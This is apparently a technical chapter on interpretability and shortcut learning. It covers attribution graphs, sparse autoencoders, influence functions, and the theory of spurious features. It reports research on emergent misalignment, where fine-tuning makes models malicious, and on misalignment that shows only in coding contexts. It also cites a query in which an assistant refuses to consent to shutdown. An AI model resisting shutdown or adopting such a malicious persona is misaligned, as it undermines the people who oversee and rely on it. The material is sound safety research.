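The 67 features in the gender experiment summarize a classifier's behaviour over a dataset, whereas an attribution graph traces how a language model produced one output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a substitute, built from sparse features like those of an SAE, for the parts of the model that process each token separately. When they run the prompt, they keep the original model's attention patterns fixed. These patterns control how information moves between tokens. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is then its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. The graph shows these effects as arrows from the words of the prompt through the features to the output, with extra nodes for what the substitute fails to reproduce. The researchers remove the weak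 arrows, group similar features, and test the resulting account by changing features in the original model.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". By their own judgment, the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the clearest cases, so a typical graph is less informative than the published examples.

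Any graph small enough to read also leaves out part of the model's computation. Marks and colleagues labeled every node of an 86-node circuit that Pythia-70M uses to match a verb to its subject across a relative clause. When they set everything outside this circuit to its average value, the model kept only 21% of its performance. Finding no spurious feature in a graph like this therefore doesn't show that the model uses none.

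In 2026, Yin and colleagues introduced a faster way to build circuits for a whole task. Their method, CircuitLasso, records activations and uses regression to predict each component from earlier ones, with a penalty that removes weak links. On 17 tasks with known circuits, it was about three times as fast as a leading method based on interventions, with nearly as few errors. But a link learned by regression may only reflect two features that occur together. In GPT-2 small, for example, the method linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation and suggest that the two often occur in the same sentence of the training data. As with a probe, finding out what the model uses requires ablating the features. When Yin and colleagues did this on the same task, their circuits performed about as well as those found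 by interventions.

### Backup components and illusory directions

Ablation can miss a part that the model uses if another part compensates for its removal. Suppose component A adds 1 to the score and component B adds 1 minus whatever A adds. Normally B adds 0, so the total is 1. When A is ablated, B adds 1 and the total is still 1. Ablating A while holding B at 0 lowers the total to 0, which shows that A was supplying the whole score.

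Someone who wants to remove a model's reliance on gender needs to know the total effect, because a repair fails if it leaves a working backup. Finding out how the model reached its answer requires the effect with the backup frozen. Backups don't always compensate for an ablation. In the verb agreement tasks of Marks and colleagues, ablating just a few features eliminated the model's performance.

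Interchange interventions can make the opposite mistake, where a component that does nothing appears to matter. Suppose a model computes $v + w$ and answers "cow" when the total is above zero. The component under study has two coordinates, $u$ and $v$, while another component sets $w$ to 1 on grass and −1 on sand. The value of $u$ is 3 on grass and −3 on sand, but the rest of the model doesn't use it. Since $v$ is 0 on every input, the component under study contributes nothing to the model's response to the ground.

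Now suppose we swap the component's activation along the diagonal, the direction in which $u$ and $v$ increase together. With a grass base of (3, 0) and a sand donor of (−3, 0), the formula gives (0, −3). The total falls from 1 to −2, and the answer is no longer "cow". The same happens for every such pair, so IIA is 100%, even on new pairs. DAS could easily find this direction. The swap works because it turns a difference in $u$, which has no effect, into a change in $v$, which normally never varies.

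Replacing the component's whole activation with the donor's exposes this case, because it gives (−3, 0) and leaves the total at 1. A direction is suspect if a swap along it has a large effect but a swap of the whole component has none. This isn't proof, because real effects in different directions can cancel. It also helps to check whether activations like (0, −3) ever occur on real inputs. The arithmetic shows only that an illusion is possible, not how common it is in trained networks. The diagonal would still be useful to someone who only wants to control the output, since changing it does change the output.

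### Objections to sparse autoencoders

The features that an SAE finds depend on the text used to train it. Lee and colleagues describe a "refusal" feature that researchers found using chat-formatted text but that didn't carry over to ordinary web text. They warn that a feature linking gender and profession might similarly function differently where the two no longer go together. This matters when studying shortcuts, because the inputs of most interest are often unlike the training data, and an ablation can have different effects on them. One remedy is to train the SAE on text from the relevant field. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), replacing the general SAE with a specialized one in the gender experiment increased profession accuracy by 1.7%, a small gain on a task where the general SAE already did well.

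Lee and colleagues also object that changing one SAE feature often affects several behaviours, and that the effect can vary between similar inputs. Karvonen and colleagues measured the first problem by training a separate probe for each of several classes, ablating the features most important to one probe, and checking whether the other probes also lost accuracy. Newer types of SAE did better on this test than the standard type that Marks and colleagues had used.

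The strongest reason for caution about SAEs is their results on practical tasks. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. Partly because of this, the team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reported a similar result on eight datasets with altered inputs, such as translated text or text with historical figures replaced by cartoon characters. Probes built on SAE features often generalized worse to these inputs than logistic regression on the raw activations.

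A probe needs labeled examples of a known property, so these comparisons leave out the main advantage of an SAE, which is to propose features that nobody has named. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also reports using SAEs to look for spurious correlations, but simple methods without SAEs gave similar results. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong alternative to compare with.

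An SAE's list of features may also be far from complete. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports an experiment on synthetic data whose true features were known. Three of four leading types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. Synthetic data may be a poor guide to language models, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the features behind them. Failing to find a shortcut with an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model has none. When an SAE does reveal a possible shortcut, ablation and input edits can confirm it even if the list of features is incomplete.

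## Tracing reliance to the training data

Edits and ablations can show that a classifier relies on grass, but not which photographs taught it to. To find those, an investigator has to ask which training examples, if someone removed them and trained the model again, would change the output. Let $f(\theta)$ be the output of interest, such as the score for "cow" on one photograph, for a model with weights $\theta$. The effect of removing example $z$ is

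$$\Delta(z) = f(\theta_{\text{without } z}) - f(\theta_{\text{all}})$$

Reliance can be traced to a training example by retraining the model without it and comparing the two models' outputs on the same photograph, whereas an input edit changes the photograph and keeps the model. Measuring this effect directly takes one training run per example, so a dataset of a million photographs would need a million runs, and even two runs on identical data can differ by chance. Most methods therefore estimate the effect.

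### Influence functions and a small example

An influence function estimates what removing an example would do from what happens when the example counts slightly less. Koh and Liang brought the idea from statistics into deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write it as

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta^*)$$

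Here $\theta^*$ stands for the trained weights, $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ for the loss on the example $z$, and $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The rightmost factor, the gradient of the loss, gives the example's pull on the weights. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ turns this pull into a shift in the weights, which is small in directions where the average loss rises steeply. The gradient of $f$ turns the shift into a change in the output. Multiplying the result by $-1/N$ estimates the effect of removing one of $N$ examples.

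Suppose a model is a single number $\theta$ fitted to the data 1, 1 and 4 with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\theta)^2$. The best fit is the mean, 2. The second derivative of the loss is 1, so $H = 1$, and the gradient for the number 4 is $\theta - 4 = -2$. With $f(\theta) = \theta$, the influence of the 4 is 2, and the estimated effect of removing it is $2 \times (-\tfrac{1}{3}) \approx -0.67$. But refitting to the remaining data lowers $\theta$ from 2 to 1, so the true change is −1.

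The formula gives the slope correctly. The error comes from following the slope in a straight line. If the 4 gets extra weight $\epsilon$, the best fit is

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \frac{2 + 4\epsilon}{1 + \epsilon}$$

The slope of this curve is 2 at $\epsilon = 0$ but 4.5 at $\epsilon = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, which removes the 4 from the data.

For a mean, the true effect of removing $k$ of $N$ numbers is $N/(N-k)$ times the linear estimate. The error is negligible when removing one number in a million, but removing half the data has twice the estimated effect. This matters for shortcuts because a model usually learns them from large groups of examples. Removing one photo of a cow on grass from among thousands hardly changes the model, and the linear estimate is least accurate for the effect of removing them all.

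The formula assumes that training reached a unique minimum of the loss, which is true for a mean but often not for a neural network. People usually stop training a network before it reaches a minimum, and many settings of the weights may fit equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore used a modified formula that estimates how the weights would change if the model had to adjust to the example while staying close to its current weights and outputs. A score can estimate that change accurately and still be a poor estimate of what retraining would do.

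So estimates need to be checked by retraining. The most direct way is to remove the top-ranked examples, train again, and compare the result with that of removing the same number of random examples, preferably over several runs. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a broader test, the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well attribution scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses a test that takes less compute, the tail-patch score, which measures whether further training on the top-ranked examples makes the output more likely. The paper also compares this score with full retraining.

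### Datamodels, TRAK and MAGIC

Datamodels start with the retraining. As *Concept Influence* (2026) describes the method, researchers train models on many subsets of the data, then fit a second, simple model that predicts the output from the subset. In the linear version, the prediction for a subset $S$ is

$$\hat{f}(S) = w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

and $w_i$ is the estimated contribution of example $i$. This captures effects that only appear when a lot of data is missing, and it averages over the randomness of training. But it takes thousands or tens of thousands of trained models to work well, according to *TRAK* (2023).

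TRAK avoids most of that computation. It treats the network's output as a linear function of the weights near their trained values. Then it compresses each example's gradient with a random projection, so the matrix it must invert is small, and averages the scores over a few trained models. The paper claims TRAK is as fast as earlier gradient methods and predicts model behaviour much better.

*MAGIC* (2025) removes a different approximation by calculating the derivative of the output through the entire training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that these derivatives predict the effects of removing data almost perfectly and take about as much compute to calculate as training does. However, each output to be explained needs its own pass through the run. The method also works only if the result changes smoothly with small changes in the data weights, which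 *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found depends on the training recipe. It explains only one run, with fixed starting weights and a fixed order of examples, and a different run on the same data might have other influential examples. Even an exact derivative gives only a linear estimate, so MAGIC too would estimate −0.67 for the mean.

### The 2023 study of large language models

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights, the first use of the method on models of this size. These models' Hessians are far too large to store, so they approximated them layer by layer with products of much smaller matrices, a method called EK-FAC. Calculating the gradients of all the training text would have taken as much compute as the original training, so they searched a sample of at least 10 million passages and used one pass for many queries.

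In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top passages shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about the Church of England in the American colonies. For the largest model, the top passage came from a science fiction story in which a computer called Hal asks the crew why they have to leave. Another top passage described a man close to death in the desert. The contrast was starker for a query about making paperclips. The smallest model's top passage was just the word "paper" repeated, while the largest model's top passages were almost all about the dangers of powerful AI.

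The influence was also spread widely. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Removing a few passages would therefore have changed little.

Word order mattered more than Grosse and colleagues expected. They invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and calculated how much differently worded versions of it influenced a prompt that ended just before his name. Rewordings kept their influence as long as the name came after the description. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply. Deleting the rest of the sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Putting Mandarin before English in one translated passage lowered its influence on an English-to-Mandarin query from 0.116 to 0.030.

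These results describe estimates that Grosse and colleagues did not check by retraining. They acknowledge that a model might learn to generalize across word orders in ways that a calculation around the final weights can't capture. They also analysed models that had not yet been fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset) to act as assistants, so the passages can't explain why the finished assistant chose one answer over another.

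### What later tests found

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests. They blame approximation errors and incomplete training. They also blame the definition of influence, because a change in the model's weights may not produce a matching change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effect of deleting or reweighting examples.

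The most careful test of relevance comes from Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*. They trained two language models, one with sentences that had a given property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("the boy hurt himself"), and one with every such sentence they could find removed from the training data. They kept only the test sentences that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences evidently mattered for these test sentences, so a good method should rank the removed sentences highly.

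They scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one. The share of top-ten sentences with the property varied a lot, even for the best methods:

| Property | Best share in the top ten (%) |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("there are few cars") | 86 |
| Words that need a negation ("anymore"), or word order in questions | up to 51 |
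| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35 |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30 |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26 |

BM25, a search formula that just counts shared words, found sentences with reflexive pronouns 100% of the time. It matched the best influence method on word order in questions but did worse on the rest.

A low share isn't necessarily a failure. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun but could still help a model with "the boy hurt himself", and most of the other top-ranked sentences for grammar were related in this way. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't retrain without the top-ranked sentences, so nobody knows which of them helped. The results for facts are even less clear. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on well-supported facts by less than 4 points, so the model didn't need those sentences for most of the facts it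 knew. For the facts that did depend on them, 66% of the top-ranked Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects.

Their results partly support the 2023 study. With more training data, the top-ranked sentences for reflexive pronouns included fewer actual reflexives and more related constructions, which resembles the shift from shared words to shared themes. But the models were small, with one training run for each amount of data, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

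### What tracing can and can't add to an edit

Tracing can find causes that don't appear in the input. The earlier classifier mistook sheep without an artificial patch for cows. Editing an input can confirm that the classifier relies on the patch, but it can't show where the classifier learned to. The influential training images might show that all the sheep in them had a patch. Tracing can also identify a mislabelled batch or a single bad source, which someone can then remove.

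But a high influence score applies to a whole training example and doesn't identify which of its properties mattered. A photograph of a cow on grass may rank highly because of the cow, the grass or the lighting. The subtraction Sindlinger and colleagues used helps separate these. If the test photograph has an edited copy with sand in place of grass, training examples that influence the score on one much more than on the other are better candidates for what taught the model about the ground. For reflexive pronouns and words that need a negation, ranking examples by their influence on the correct sentence alone worked much less well than the subtraction.

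A ranking of training examples does not replace the test for reliance. Adebayo and colleagues found such rankings, along with other kinds of explanation, ineffective for detecting unknown shortcuts. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) also warns that the examples that most influenced a model may not be the best ones to train it on next.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Tracing is easier in fine-tuning because the dataset is small and researchers can replace all of it. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and reported that the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions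 fixed in advance. Editing those questions could not have identified insecure code as the cause.

The important control presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Bad code and apparent bad intent always occurred together in the original data, and the control separated them. The result suggests that the model had generalized from the apparent intent.

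Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. The incorrect answers caused broad misalignment in every field and the correct ones didn't, so fine-tuning on a narrow topic isn't enough to cause it. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned in much the same way, which rules out the explanation that fine-tuning had merely weakened its refusals. Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers also caused broad misalignment, even though a reward contains much less information than a written answer.

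### The internal features that carry the effect

Wang and colleagues compared the activations of a sparse autoencoder's 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features that had increased most and steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations. Ten features had a strong effect. Adding the strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples also reversed the misalignment caused by the insecure code.

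In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this on four open models and then tried to trace the features to text. Steering with a single feature raised the misalignment rate of Gemma 3 27B to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. Steering with features picked at random from those that had shifted most had almost no effect on the three models where they tried it.

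They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the harmful features. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. To test whether such text could cause the problem, they fine-tuned models on it. The table gives results for Gemma 3 27B at one learning rate:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers (%) | Incoherent answers (%) |
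|---|---|---|
| Subtly harmful medical advice | 35.0 | 5.4 |
| Top web documents, cleaned up | 4.6 | 32.1 |
| Synthetic questions and answers based on top documents | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Synthetic questions and answers based on random documents | 4.0 | similar to the row above |

The documents' content matters, since synthetic answers based on the top documents had more than twice the effect of answers based on random documents. But the human-written text didn't produce coherent misalignment, so either the question-and-answer format or the phrasing of machine-written text must also contribute. The experiment can't separate the two.

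The study by Vetter and colleagues doesn't show where the features came from. They ranked documents by activation, which is a correlation. The documents also came from a substitute collection, because the companies behind the models haven't published their training data. A direct test would train a model from an early stage with and without documents that rank highly, as Sindlinger and colleagues did for grammar.

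### Removing a concept during training

Steering shows that a feature can cause misalignment, but not that fine-tuning has to use that feature to produce it. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests this by removing a concept's directions from the activations while the model trains. In the notation used earlier for swaps, it multiplies each activation by $I - Q^\top Q$, so fine-tuning can't use the concept to fit the data. If the model still learns the narrow task but the broad change no longer appears, the broad change depended on the concept. Removing the same number of random directions serves as a control.

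Nadaf ran a closely related test on Qwen2.5-14B. He found directions in the model's activations by having the unmodified model read identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Because only the prompts differed, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding Nadaf's directions to the unmodified model raised the share to as much as 45.4%.

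Those are large effects, but the intervention also eliminated the narrow behaviour the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. The model may have avoided broad misalignment because it hardly learned from the bad advice. The random control rules out general damage from removing a few directions, but it doesn't rule out this explanation. A convincing result would need to show that the narrow behaviour survives when the broad misalignment is prevented.

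*BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports a similar experiment with sparse autoencoder features. Blocking 20 random features during fine-tuning didn't reduce misalignment, and blocking the 20 that had shifted most reduced it only partly. Blocking features that had also passed a causal test worked much better. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found another trade-off between safety and learning. A penalty for departing from the original model's outputs reduced misalignment but made tasks that required a large departure harder to learn. Mixing in carefully chosen safety examples preserved more of the learning.

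A low rate of misaligned answers on the standard questions can also be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations looked aligned on the usual evaluation. But they gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding, and the rate rose with the share of insecure code in the mixture. This held for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Checking whether the broad misalignment has been removed therefore requires tests in contexts that resemble the fine-tuning data.

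### Competing explanations

One explanation is that the model treats the fine-tuning data as evidence about the assistant's character. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes a version called the persona selection model. In this account, an assistant that inserts security flaws is probably malicious or sarcastic, so training makes such a character more likely everywhere. This explanation fits the security-course control well, but it doesn't predict how consistent the new character will be.

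Nadaf contrasts this with an explanation based on accumulation, in which training changes whatever weights help with the narrow task, and some of those weights happen to affect other behaviour. In his experiment, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four fields increased broad misalignment, whereas accumulation alone should have diluted it. The directions for reckless speakers also existed before fine-tuning and overlapped strongly between fields. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that activations from before fine-tuning helped to predict how misaligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

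Other results from Nadaf's model fit the first explanation less well. The first training step on insecure code moved the model slightly further towards misaligned answers than the same code with an educational framing, but a step on ordinary harmless conversation moved it further than either. After training, the models given insecure code produced 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and those given educational code produced 4.5% to 8.0%. So the educational-code control result, which made the original finding striking, did not reproduce in this model, where code had a weak effect to begin with.

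A third possibility is that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by fine-tuning on harmful data while also training the model to preserve how it answers questionnaires in the role of many characters. If the assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, this damage wouldn't be necessary for the harmful behavior.

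## Why training favours a spurious feature when an invariant one is enough

Tracing can identify the photographs that led a classifier to rely on grass, but it doesn't explain why training put any weight on grass when the animal's shape was enough to get every answer right. Nagarajan and colleagues explain this for linear classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of the features, and then look for the same causes in neural networks.

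In some tasks, ordinary training relies on the background even though the shape determines the label through a simple linear rule and the background predicts the wrong label for some training examples. Older explanations assume that the invariant feature (here, the shape) is too noisy to predict the label alone, or that the spurious feature (the background) is simpler to learn. Neither assumption holds in these tasks.

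### The four-point puzzle

We can reduce each photograph to two numbers. The shape $x_{\text{inv}}$ equals the label $y$, which is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The ground $x_{\text{sp}}$ equals $yB$ with probability $p$ and $-yB$ otherwise, where $B$ is the size of the spurious feature and $p$ is at least one half. The dataset then has only four distinct points: cows on grass, camels on sand, cows on sand and camels on grass.

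The margin of a training point is its score multiplied by its label, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Among classifiers that give every training point a margin of at least 1, the max-margin classifier has the smallest weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). It matters here because of how gradient descent, the usual training procedure, behaves. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, under some conditions, when gradient descent trains a linear classifier on separable data, the direction of the weights converges to the max-margin direction.

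For the four points, the requirements are

$$w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}}B \ge 1 \ \text{(majority)}, \qquad w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{sp}}B \ge 1 \ \text{(minority)}$$

Any weight on the ground helps one group and hurts the other, and $w_{\text{inv}}$ has to grow to make up for it. The smallest weights that meet the requirements are therefore $w_{\text{inv}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{sp}} = 0$. The number of photographs in each group doesn't appear in these requirements, so one cow on sand among a million photographs is enough to bring the weight on the ground to zero. The classifier uses the ground only when there are no minority points. With $B = 1$, it then gives both features a weight of 0.5.

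On real images, the max-margin classifier relies on the background, although by the reasoning above it should ignore it. Nagarajan and colleagues trained one to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They turned each image into 50,000 random features, enough for a linear classifier to separate the classes, and added one more number, +100 or −100, to stand in for the background. In training, this number agreed with the label at a rate they chose, and in testing it always disagreed. As the rate rose from 50% to 100%, test accuracy fell steadily. The same happened with two classes of CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs.

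### Five constraints and the failures they exclude

Something about real images must be missing from the four points. To narrow down what it is, Nagarajan and colleagues define a class of easy-to-learn tasks by five constraints, each of which excludes a more obvious reason for failure:

| Constraint | What it requires | Failure it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully predictive invariant feature | The ideal classifier makes no errors in any domain | The invariant feature is noisy, so the spurious one adds real information |
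| Identical invariant distribution | The invariant feature is distributed the same way in every domain | Animals in the test photographs are harder to recognize, for example because they are half hidden |
| Conditional independence | Among examples with the same label, the spurious feature is unrelated to the invariant one | The two features follow a joint pattern in training that later breaks |
| Two-valued spurious feature | The spurious feature is one number, either $-B$ or $+B$ in training | Many weak spurious features add up to a strong one |
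| Identity mapping | The two features enter the classifier as separate coordinates | The input mixes the features, so the classifier can't easily use one without the other |

A test set of harder animals can cause errors even without a spurious feature. Suppose the true boundary lies at $x_{\text{inv}} = -0.5$, but all the training animals lie at ±2 or ±3. The max-margin classifier puts its boundary at 0. If the test cows lie at −0.4, the classifier misclassifies them all.

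Suppose an invariant feature $x_{\text{inv}}$, the animal's shape, and a spurious feature $x_{\text{sp}}$ add up to 1 for every cow and −1 for every camel. The sum separates the classes more widely than shape alone, so the classifier weights both features equally even though shape would be enough.

Many weak features can together mislead a network, as happened in an experiment that used MNIST images with a second channel. Each pixel in that channel agreed with the label 55% of the time in one training domain and 60% in the other. A single such pixel barely predicts the label, but a majority vote over all 784 pixels is right more than 99% of the time, even at 55% agreement. When every pixel in the channel disagreed with the label in testing, the network's accuracy dropped to zero.

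A max-margin classifier can put weight on a spurious feature that is uncorrelated with the label if an input mixes that feature with the invariant one. Suppose the classifier receives $x_{\text{inv}}$ and $x_{\text{inv}} + x_{\text{sp}}$, where $x_{\text{inv}} = y$ and $x_{\text{sp}}$ is 0.5 or −0.5 regardless of the label. In training, the sign of the second input always matches the label. The max-margin weights are 0.8 and 0.4, so the score is $1.2\,x_{\text{inv}} + 0.4\,x_{\text{sp}}$, and a cow ($y = 1$) with $x_{\text{sp}}$ below −3 is classified as a camel.

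Nagarajan and colleagues produced this failure in a ResNet, a standard type of image network. They added a line to the last colour channel of every CIFAR10 image, whatever its class. When they brightened the line in testing, as a faulty camera might, accuracy fell by about 27 points to 57.6%. They then repeated the experiment with the photograph erased from that channel, leaving only the line. Brightening the line no longer reduced accuracy, which is good evidence that mixing the line with the photograph in one channel caused the failure.

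Real tasks will often violate several of these constraints. If a model still fails when all five hold, something else must be causing the failure, and the analysis finds two such causes.

### Geometric skew

A linear classifier that uses only the invariant features needs some minimum weight norm to give every training point a margin of at least 1. Adding a point can never lower this minimum, because the classifier still has to satisfy all the old requirements. In the four-point dataset, adding points doesn't raise it either, since every cow has the same shape. With the random features of MNIST, the minimum norm kept rising as the dataset grew from 100 to 6,400 points. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect this is because a larger sample contains more of the rare, hard examples.

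The minority group is a small sample, so it needs a smaller norm than the whole dataset does. Let $\mathbf{w}_{\min}$ be the smallest weights on the invariant features that classify the minority group with a margin of at least 1, and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}$ the smallest that do so for all the data. The geometric skew is the gap between the two norms, and the ratio

$$r = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{w}_{\min} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{w}_{\text{all}} \rVert}$$

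measures it. A small $r$ means a large skew.

This skew can arise even if hard-to-classify animals are equally common on both backgrounds. Suppose 1% of animals are in awkward poses, and the dataset has 950 majority and 50 minority photographs. The majority group will contain nine or ten of these animals on average, but there is a 60% chance that the minority group contains none.

Let an ordinary animal have $x_{\text{inv}} = \pm 1$ and an awkward one ±0.2, with all the awkward ones in the majority group, and let $B = 1$. A classifier that ignores the ground needs $w_{\text{inv}} = 5$ to give the awkward animals a margin of 1. If it uses the ground, the requirements that matter are

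$$0.2\,w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1, \qquad w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1$$

The smallest-norm solution is $w_{\text{inv}} \approx 1.67$ and $w_{\text{sp}} \approx 0.67$, which has a norm of about 1.79, compared with 5 for the classifier that ignores the ground. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the ground. It classifies every training photograph correctly, but it gives an awkward cow on sand a score of $0.33 - 0.67 \approx -0.33$ and so labels it a camel.

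### Bounds on the spurious weight

The general argument has the same structure. Setting $w_{\text{sp}} = 1/B$ gives the majority group a margin of 1 from the background alone and subtracts 1 from the margins of the minority group. The invariant weights then only need to reach a margin of 2 on the minority group, without pointing the wrong way on the majority. That takes a norm of about $2\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\min}\rVert$, so the max-margin classifier satisfies

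$$\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert \le \sqrt{4\lVert \mathbf{w}_{\min} \rVert^2 + 1/B^2}$$

Now take $B = 1$. If the classifier puts weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ on the background, its invariant part must still supply a margin of $1 - w_{\text{sp}}$ on every point, and this takes a norm of at least $(1 - w_{\text{sp}})\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}\rVert$. Unless $w_{\text{sp}}$ is large, that exceeds the limit just given, so there is a lower bound on $w_{\text{sp}}$. The upper bound comes from the minority group. There the invariant part has to supply $1 + w_{\text{sp}}$, which takes a norm of at least $(1 + w_{\text{sp}})\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\min}\rVert$, and the total can't exceed $\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}\rVert$ because ignoring the background is always an option. In its informal version, Theorem 1 of Nagarajan and colleagues reads

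$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If $r = 0.01$, the weight on the background is at least 0.8. Flipping the background changes the score by twice the weight, so a point with a margin of 1 drops to −0.6 or lower and is misclassified. If $r = 0.9$, the weight is at most about 0.11, and the same flip leaves a margin of at least about 0.78.

The published lower bound is looser than it needs to be. The proof has $r^2$ under the square root where the theorem has $r$, along with a term that is negligible when $\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}\rVert$ is large. Without that term, the proof gives $1 - 2r$:

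| $r$ | Published lower bound | Lower bound from the proof | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 0.5 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | none | none | 0.11 |

The theorem as published stops guaranteeing any reliance on the spurious feature once $r$ reaches 0.25, while its proof guarantees some up to about 0.5. In the example with awkward poses, $r$ is 0.2 and the true weight is 0.67. The published bound on that weight is 0.11, and the bound from the proof, which includes an extra term, is 0.55. The bounds are meant to show how reliance changes with the skew and aren't suitable for calculating the weight in a particular model.

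The extra term is $1/(4B^2\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}\rVert^2)$, which grows as the spurious feature gets fainter. So when the background is fainter, the theorem guarantees that the classifier uses it only if the minority group is smaller. Likewise, if the invariant feature separates the classes so widely that $\lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}\rVert$ is already small, using the background helps little.

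### Where geometric skew appeared in experiments

The cleanest test outside images used a linear classifier, so the theorem applies almost directly. Nagarajan and colleagues used records of people's height, weight and habits to separate lower from higher levels of obesity. Whether someone used public transport had almost no correlation with the label, and a max-margin classifier trained on the original data gave this feature 0.008 of the weight norm. They then selected a biased training set in which public transport use agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The feature's share of the norm rose to 0.12, and accuracy was 99.5% on test cases where it agreed with the label and 57.2% where it disagreed. They also confirmed that the norm needed to fit the data using the other features grows with the number of people.

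A ResNet was trained on CIFAR10 images with coloured lines drawn on them. The lines had ten colour patterns, one for each class, and half of the training images had the pattern of their own class. This is the cow and camel problem with ten classes. The ResNet's accuracy was 84.6% on images like the training data and 72.5% when the correlation between pattern and class no longer held. The drop would probably have been larger if fewer than half of the training images had contradicted the shortcut.

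The tinted cats and dogs mentioned earlier are a stranger case, since the tint didn't predict the animal. Each picture was made by splitting a grey image between the blue and green channels and leaving the red channel empty. Most were blue, with 95% of the image in the blue channel and 5% in the green. Only about 20 of the 18,000 training images had the reverse split, which made them green. When all the test images were green, accuracy was 58%, not much better than guessing. The failure was milder when 10% of the training images were green.

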